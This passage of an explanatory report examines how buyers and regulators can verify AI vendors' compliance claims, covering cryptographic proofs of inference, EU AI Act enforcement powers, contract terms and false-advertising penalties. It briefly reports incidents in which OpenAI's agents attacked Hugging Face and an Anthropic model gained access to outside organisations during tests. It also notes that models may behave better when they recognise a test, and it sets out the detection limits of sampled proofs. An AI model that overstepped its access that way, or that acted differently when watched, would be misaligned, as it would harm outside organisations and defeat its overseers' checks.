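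Zero-knowledge proofs take too much computation to attach to every answer, so researchers have looked for ways to prove only a sample. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the seller publishes a hash of the model and returns a short commitment to its internal calculations with each answer. An auditor sends questions as an ordinary customer, then identifies herself and demands proofs for the answers she received. The seller has already committed to those calculations, so it can't redo them with the right model. It needs to store only about a kilobyte per token for the proofs.

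An auditor who demanded 30 proofs would have about a 96% chance of catching a seller that used a substitute for one answer in ten (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96), assuming each proof would expose a substitute. Statistical tests can miss substitution at this rate.

A single altered score would almost certainly go undetected, as with a sampled log. For a disputed decision, the company would need a proof of that particular answer, which the seller could provide only if it had kept the data.

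Other methods check a sample of the calculations that produce an answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) verified selected paths through a 7-billion-parameter model in about 12 milliseconds. Each proof includes the parameters along those paths, so it reveals a little of the model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extended a similar idea to a 70-billion-parameter model. According to Song, it proved five of the model's 163 blocks in 21 minutes, so a seller that had altered only one block would probably escape detection.

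In FlashProve-Next, Song tries to prove the computation a company actually runs, rather than a version converted to whole numbers. The method commits to the ordinary calculations behind an answer and checks random parts of them, allowing for normal rounding errors. If half the parts were wrong, the chance that 20 random checks would all miss the errors is about one in a million (0.5²⁰).

At the default settings, a seller could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the words, and still pass. Lowering this limit to a tenth would require 2,073 checks instead of 315, about 6.6 times as much work. Substituting a cheaper model makes nearly every part of the computation wrong, so the default should catch it, but a seller that makes small deliberate edits could stay within the limit. In a full test on a small model, proving an answer took about 100 times as long as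 producing it, and Song suggests proving at most 1% of answers.

### From a proved score to compliance

If Tarnbrook proves that Rank 4.2 scored 0.85 on the auditor's data and that every later answer comes from the same model, that score is beyond reasonable doubt. Its relevance to the logistics company still depends on whether the 2,000 test applications resemble the ones the company receives.

A proof doesn't reduce chance error either. If Rank selected 20% of 1,000 men and 17% of 1,000 women, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would still run from about 0.71 to 1.02.

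A vendor that chooses the data can also prove its results on five datasets and publish only the best. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave partly prevents this, because it publishes a signed statement when it starts as well as when it finishes. An auditor who saw five starts and one result would know to ask about the other four runs. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the proof will accurately record the better behaviour.

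Tarnbrook rents its language model from the AI lab and doesn't have the model's parameters, so it can't commit to them or prove anything about them. An enclave running Tarnbrook's part of Rank could sign what the lab's service returned, but it couldn't verify which model produced it. A proof for the whole product therefore needs the lab's cooperation.

A proof also needs a statement that a computer can evaluate, so proofs suit measurable requirements and some requirements about records. Tarnbrook could prove, for example, that recruiters overrode 2% of the recommendations in a committed log. But no program can determine whether human oversight is effective, as Article 14 of the AI Act requires it to be. Tarnbrook could also prove that a test result met a threshold, but not that the threshold was appropriate.

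The word "compliant" can be misleading in these systems. In Scaramuzza and colleagues' example, the workflow returns "compliant" if the declared model produced the bank's credit score, even if that score is discriminatory. Before issuing a certificate, their auditor combines the proof with other evidence, including the origin of the test data and whether the proved statement matches the legal requirement. A vendor that advertised its product as "compliant" would probably not mention that this other evidence is needed.

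### Who uses these methods

Enclaves are already used commercially, mostly to keep customers' data private. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Azure cloud, which runs language models in enclaves and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software and the system's instructions. Customers can check that policy against the chip's signature. If Tarnbrook rented its language model through such a service, it could find out which version of the model scored an application. The same paper proposes using enclaves to audit AI systems that help assess applications for public grants.

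Zero-knowledge proofs for large models are at an earlier stage. Anthropic calls FlashProve "intermediate progress", according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). FlashProve works only if the provider cooperates. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with future limits on the pace of AI development. In August, the start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding to sell such proofs. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes Attestable's published benchmarks as early results from a single GPU.

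It is unclear whether any regulator has accepted a cryptographic proof or an enclave's signature as evidence of compliance. Marino and Lane noted in January that researchers still considered it an open problem to verify facts about an AI system without direct access to it. The AI Act's assessment procedures don't mention such proofs. Tarnbrook could include one with the test reports in its technical documentation, and an authority would decide how much weight to give it.

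A commitment is useful even without a proof. The logistics company could ask Tarnbrook to send it a hash of each version of Rank on the day of release, which takes almost no effort and reveals no secrets. If an authority later demanded the version used to reject a particular applicant, the authority could hash the version Tarnbrook handed over and check that it matched the hash sent at release.

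## Legal powers to demand evidence, contracts and penalties for false claims

An authority can order Tarnbrook to hand over evidence about Rank, but the logistics company has to negotiate for most of it before signing a contract. How far either can rely on Tarnbrook's answers depends partly on the consequences Tarnbrook would face for giving a false one.

### What a national authority can demand

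Tarnbrook rents its language model from another company, so a national market surveillance authority would supervise Rank. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, the authority gets full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, as far as its task requires. The provider can give this access remotely.

The authority can access source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and if tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Suppose women complain that Rank marks them down for career breaks. The authority would first read the documentation and submit pairs of applications with and without a break. If the scores differed and the documents didn't explain why, it could request the code. It might find a rule that subtracts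 five points for any gap longer than six months.

But if the language model itself penalises the gap, inspecting the code around it will reveal little. Article 74 doesn't mention a model's parameters, although Annex VII expressly gives notified bodies access to them as a last resort. An authority could argue that its general powers cover parameters too, and a vendor could dispute that.

Those general powers come from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which lets authorities inspect without warning and obtain products under a cover identity. Article 74 lets them do both remotely. An inspector could open a Rank account in the name of an invented bakery and submit test applications, and Tarnbrook would have no reason to treat the bakery differently from other customers.

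If the AI lab holds the missing information, the national authority can ask the AI Office for it. Under Article 75, the AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. Equality bodies, which enforce anti-discrimination law, can also get documents under the Act, but since the July 2026 amendment they must request them through the market surveillance authority.

These powers are of little use against Rank until the high-risk rules start in December 2027. If Tarnbrook relies on the exemption for systems already on sale, the powers may not apply to an unchanged Rank 4.2 even after that date. Many authorities were also late to organise. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact.

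### The AI Office's powers over AI systems

If the AI lab sold a hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the tool instead. Articles 75a to 75c of the European Union's amending regulation set out the Office's powers.

The AI Office can ask a lab for information by simple request or by formal decision. The lab may decline a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. If it receives a formal decision, it must answer or challenge the decision before the Court of Justice.

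Officials can also inspect the lab's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices. Where national law requires a court's permission, the judge checks that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive but may not review whether the inspection is necessary. A lab that does all its development in California may have little in Europe to inspect, so it could matter more that the AI Office can order a company to provide access to its AI system and explain it, and to retain data it would otherwise delete. The office may also appoint outside experts and auditors to help.

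The access order isn't subject to the two conditions that apply to source code. However, a recital bars the AI Office from using a general power to avoid the limits on a more specific one, so a lab could insist on those conditions if the order amounted to a demand for its code.

A company that refuses to cooperate faces periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. A lab with a turnover of €7.3 billion a year takes in €20 million a day, so the penalty could reach €1 million a day. That makes stalling expensive, but it might not persuade a lab to reveal something that would cost it far more.

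An investigation can end with binding commitments from the company. The AI Office can reopen the case if the company breaks them or used misleading information to get them accepted. It must also publish its decisions on commitments and violations, naming the company and any penalty, which would give buyers evidence they couldn't have demanded themselves.

### The first requests for information

The enforcement that has made the news since August 2026 relies on separate powers, which cover general-purpose models but not the products built on them. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and order corrections. In extreme cases it can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as its spokesman emphasised in September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission,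 *Article 101*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained these powers. According to Mätzler, they were titled "Simple request for information", but Article 101 allows fines for not complying with a request and makes no exception for simple ones. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. By 1 September the Commission had written to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

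OpenAI and Anthropic received further questions in October about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and an Anthropic model that had gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. In November, the Commission was asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

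Bloomberg reported that formal investigations may follow in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a defence because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption covers the incidents, the Commission might be unable to impose a fine even if it obtained every document it wanted.

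The requests show that the Commission is willing to ask questions, but it's too early to tell whether it can check the answers. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out in an open letter, described by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to develop the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

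### What it costs to mislead an authority

Under Article 99(5), a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request from a notified body or national authority can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover. For large companies, the cap is the higher of the two figures, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies and, since the amendment, to small mid-caps.

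The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is up to three times the maximum for giving an authority a misleading answer, which weakens the incentive to answer honestly. Suppose Tarnbrook has a turnover of €20 million and an authority asks about a fault that Tarnbrook has hidden. The maximum fine is €600,000 for the fault and €200,000 for a misleading answer, so Tarnbrook risks €600,000 if it admits the fault and €800,000 if it lies and the authority finds out. With both fines at their maximum, lying has the lower expected cost if the chance of discovery is below 75% (600 ÷ 800).

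Authorities have to consider a company's cooperation and intent when they set fines, so Tarnbrook would probably pay much less than the maximum if it were honest. If admitting the fault cost €200,000, lying would be cheaper on average only when the chance of discovery was below 25%. Authorities could get more truthful answers by announcing that they will reduce fines substantially for companies that admit faults early.

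Article 99(5) applies to replies to authorities, so it doesn't cover the advertising on Tarnbrook's website. The instructions for use have more legal weight. They must contain "complete, correct and clear" information, as RGPD's *Article 13* shows, and once the high-risk rules apply, a false accuracy figure in them could cost Tarnbrook up to 3% of its turnover. The logistics company can ask Tarnbrook to put its 88% figure in the instructions as well as in the brochure, and should ask why if Tarnbrook hesitates.

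### What buyers get without bargaining

The AI Act gives deployers few rights to information beyond the instructions for use, but many duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system, to monitor it, and to suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed could create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that it finds is missing from the EU database.

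The logistics company will therefore need its own evidence. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that many companies would offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would be the name of the recruiter who reviews Rank's recommendations, a list of the situations in which she must intervene, and a record of what she did when something went wrong.

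The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the company an audit right that the AI Act doesn't. The GDPR requires the company's contract with Tarnbrook to let the company, or an auditor it appoints, check how Tarnbrook handles applications on the company's behalf. Tarnbrook can't refuse this in its standard terms. The audit can cover Tarnbrook's promise never to train on customers' applications, because Tarnbrook may use the data only as the company instructs. It can't extend to Rank's accuracy.

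Tarnbrook is also a buyer, and it can't document a language model whose inner workings it has never seen. Article 25(4) therefore requires its written agreement with the AI lab to give it whatever it needs to comply fully. The amended wording names AI models, and either company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for a breach. If the lab sent Tarnbrook a link to its public documentation and refused to discuss anything else, Tarnbrook could now argue that the lab was also breaking the law.

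The duty starts in December 2027 with the other high-risk rules, and it covers only what is "necessary". A lab could argue that test results are enough and that access to activations is unnecessary. 高 describes a channel that the Commission has opened for companies that build on general-purpose models, and Tarnbrook can use it to complain about gaps in the lab's documentation. The logistics company isn't a party to the agreement and benefits only if Tarnbrook passes on what it learns.

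### Contract terms that make a claim checkable

The logistics company can bargain for the rest. Vendors' standard contracts often include a term on each of these subjects, but in wording that commits them to very little:

| Term | Wording that gives the buyer little | Wording the buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | "Rank complies with applicable law." | "Rank 4.2 meets Articles 12 and 15 of the AI Act, whether or not they yet apply." |
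| Audit | "Tarnbrook will provide reasonable information." | "Once a year, and after any discrimination complaint, an auditor chosen by the customer may inspect the logs, test register and training data." |
| Changes | "Tarnbrook may improve the service at any time." | "Tarnbrook will give 30 days' notice of any change to Rank, its language model or that model's instructions." |
| Logs | "Logs are available on request." | "The customer may export every score, with its date and version numbers, each month." |
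| Remedy | "Tarnbrook will make reasonable efforts to correct faults." | "If the warranty is untrue, the customer may leave at once and receive a refund for the affected months." |

A warranty of compliance with "applicable law" does not currently cover the high-risk requirements. A warranty can also cover a measurable result, such as an impact ratio of at least 0.80. The parties then need to agree on whose applicants they will count and how many, or they will later dispute whether a ratio of 0.76 was due to chance.

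Vendors usually resist audits because they fear exposing their secrets. One compromise is to use an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement and tells the customer only whether each warranty is true, with reasons. Tarnbrook might also agree more readily if the customer pays for the audit unless the auditor finds a breach. The contract should require Tarnbrook to obtain matching audit rights from the AI lab, since the auditor will otherwise be unable to examine the language model.

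Notice of a change is useful only if the customer can act on it. Thirty days' notice would let the company run its old applications through the new version, if Tarnbrook offers the two versions side by side. Urgent security fixes need an exception that allows notice afterwards.

The remedy deserves the most attention because vendors commonly limit their liability to one year's fees. Suppose the logistics company pays €30,000 a year and discovers that Rank wrongly rejected applicants for months. Reviewing 10,000 applications by hand at €15 each would cost €150,000, five times the limit. The company could ask for a higher limit for breaches of the compliance warranty, or for Tarnbrook to pay for the review. A right to leave and get a refund is easier to enforce than a claim for damages because the company wouldn't have to prove how much it lost.

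Buyers can use the EU's model contractual clauses for AI procurement instead of drafting their own. A network of public buyers supported by the Commission publishes them, with one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other AI, and last updated them in March 2025. The high-risk version turns the Act's requirements on data, logging, documentation, oversight and accuracy into contractual duties, so a vendor that signed it today would owe them to the customer before the law required them. It also lets the buyer audit and requires the vendor to help explain individual decisions.

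The clauses are written for public bodies, though a private company can adapt them. They are designed to be attached to a contract and do not cover liability, payment or intellectual property, so the buyer still has to negotiate what happens if the vendor breaks them.

### Buyers without bargaining power

A bakery with 12 employees won't get Tarnbrook to change its contract, but it can still ask for terms that Tarnbrook can easily meet, such as an email before each change and a button for exporting scores. It can also choose a monthly subscription over a discounted three-year contract, so that it can leave the next month without needing a lawyer.

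The EU's Data Act helps a little. Under the Act, certain unfair terms about data don't bind a business if the other side imposed them without negotiation. The Act presumes a term is unfair if it stops a customer from getting a copy of data the customer provided or generated. The bakery could use this rule to demand a copy of its own applications, but Tarnbrook might argue that the rule doesn't cover the scores because Tarnbrook generated them.

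Small buyers can also act together. If 200 members of a trade association each contributed €100, they could pay €20,000 for one audit of Rank, and Tarnbrook would find 200 customers harder to ignore than one. Large customers can also help small ones unintentionally, because once Tarnbrook has agreed to notify a city government of changes, it may find it simpler to send the same email to everyone.

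### Penalties for false advertising in the United States

In the best-known case about a false claim of AI compliance, the company accessiBe advertised that its AI plug-in, accessWidget, could make any website meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the international standard for making sites usable by people with disabilities. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that this claim was false and that the plug-in failed to fix basic elements such as menus, headings, tables and images. The FTC also accused the company of presenting paid reviews as independent opinions.

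accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million, and the FTC made the order final in April. The order bars the company from claiming that its automated products can make a website compliant unless it has evidence for the claim.

The case was unusually easy to investigate because the guidelines are public and mostly specific, and anyone could open a customer's website with a screen reader and find an unlabelled image. Even so, the FTC acted more than three years after the National Federation of the Blind condemned the company's practices in 2021. Rank's faults are much harder to see from outside.

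Two other FTC cases are closer to Tarnbrook's claims. In December 2024, the FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked evidence for its claim that its face recognition software had no gender or racial bias. In April 2025, it alleged that Workado's detector of AI-written text, advertised as 98% accurate, was 53% accurate in independent testing. Under American law, an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If a vendor claims that its tool is unbiased, the FTC therefore only has to prove that the vendor lacked adequate evidence for the claim, not that the tool is biased.

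Neither company had to pay anything. The FTC usually can't fine a company for its first deceptive claim, but it can seek more than $50,000 for each later violation of an order. A vendor can therefore expect to keep much of what it earns from a false claim before the FTC notices.

Lying to the US government is more expensive, because under the False Claims Act a seller can owe three times the government's loss plus penalties. A whistleblower who brings the case gets a share of the money recovered. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million, without admitting liability, to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with weak cybersecurity while claiming they met recognised standards. The former employee who brought the case received $1.9 million. A payment like that is a much stronger reason to come forward than the protection from dismissal that EU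 law offers.

### The EU's blacklist and its limits

The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices lists practices that are always unlawful, so an authority doesn't have to show that they influenced anyone. One entry prohibits displaying a trust mark or quality mark without authorisation. Another prohibits claiming that a public or private body has approved a product when it hasn't, or making such a claim without complying with the terms of the approval.

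"Approved by the EU" would clearly fall under the blacklist. "ISO 42001 certified" probably would too if Tarnbrook's certificate had expired. "EU AI Act compliant" is harder to challenge, because it isn't a claim that anyone approved Rank. A newer entry, in force since September 2026, prohibits presenting a legal requirement for all products in a category as a special feature of one's own. After December 2027, it might cover vendors that advertise compliance as an advantage over their competitors.

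But the directive protects consumers, so it doesn't cover the logistics company, which is a business. It would apply if Tarnbrook sold job seekers an app that scored their CVs. For sales between businesses, EU law has only a shorter directive on misleading advertising, which has no blacklist. The buyer or a competitor has to show that the advertisement is likely to deceive, and that it is likely either to affect buyers' decisions or to harm a competitor.

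National law can go further. France also applies its blacklist of misleading practices to sales between businesses. In the Netherlands, where the logistics company hires, an advertiser sued over a factual claim generally has to prove that the claim is correct. A Dutch court could therefore require Tarnbrook to produce the evidence behind "independently bias-audited".

A competitor may be the most likely party to sue. Suing would cost the logistics company more in legal fees than it pays for Rank, but a rival vendor that had paid for thorough tests would be losing customers to one that hadn't, and would also know which questions to ask.

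### Whether penalties can replace checks before sale

If penalties made honesty the cheaper choice, there would be less need to check products before sale. A vendor that thinks only about money will skip its tests if:

saving from skipping them > chance of being caught × total cost of being caught

Suppose thorough testing would cost Tarnbrook €150,000, and the maximum fine is again €600,000. Each year the national authority examines 10 of the 500 hiring tools on the market, chosen at random, and always finds the fault. Over five years, Tarnbrook's chance of being caught is about 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵), so the expected fine is about €58,000, less than half the €150,000 it would save by skipping the tests.

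To deter Tarnbrook at these odds, a fine would have to be about €1.6 million, or 8% of its turnover, which is more than the Act allows. A vendor with a turnover of €2 billion would face a maximum fine of €60 million and an expected fine of almost €6 million, so the same ten inspections could deter it. The lower limits for small companies protect them from ruin, but they also mean that deterring small vendors from making false claims takes more inspections.

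If the authority examined 30 tools a year instead of 10, Tarnbrook's chance of being caught would rise to about 27% and its expected fine to €160,000, slightly more than testing costs. If being caught also cost Tarnbrook €1 million in refunds and cancelled contracts, its expected loss would be about €154,000 even with only ten inspections. A buyer who negotiates a good remedy therefore makes Tarnbrook's claim a little more credible to everyone else.

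These figures are based on the assumption that vendors calculate carefully, and Volkswagen's history is a reason to doubt that. Its engineers installed the test-detecting software although the company risked American fines of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion in total. The scandal cost the company more than €30 billion. The people responsible presumably didn't expect to be caught, in which case even larger fines would have made little difference. Research on ordinary crime also finds that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment, although companies may respond differently.

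In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with advance regulation and concluded that penalties after the event work best when the seller knows more about the risk than the regulator, can afford to pay for the harm, and is likely to face a claim. Tarnbrook meets the first condition, since it knows Rank better than any official. It may not meet the second, because a small vendor can go bankrupt, as PIP did. It mostly fails the third, because rejected applicants rarely learn that they have a claim.

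Checks before sale cost even careful vendors money, and they can't catch faults introduced by later updates. They are easiest to justify where the harm is serious, hard to notice and hard to reverse. Unfair hiring fits that description better than an inaccessible website does.

Checking a random sample of products before sale would be cheaper. If the authority examined one declaration in five and blocked the products that failed, Tarnbrook's chance of an early check would be 20%, about twice its five-year risk in the first example. If its product failed, Tarnbrook would lose the launch in addition to paying any fine, and applicants would never encounter the blocked versions.
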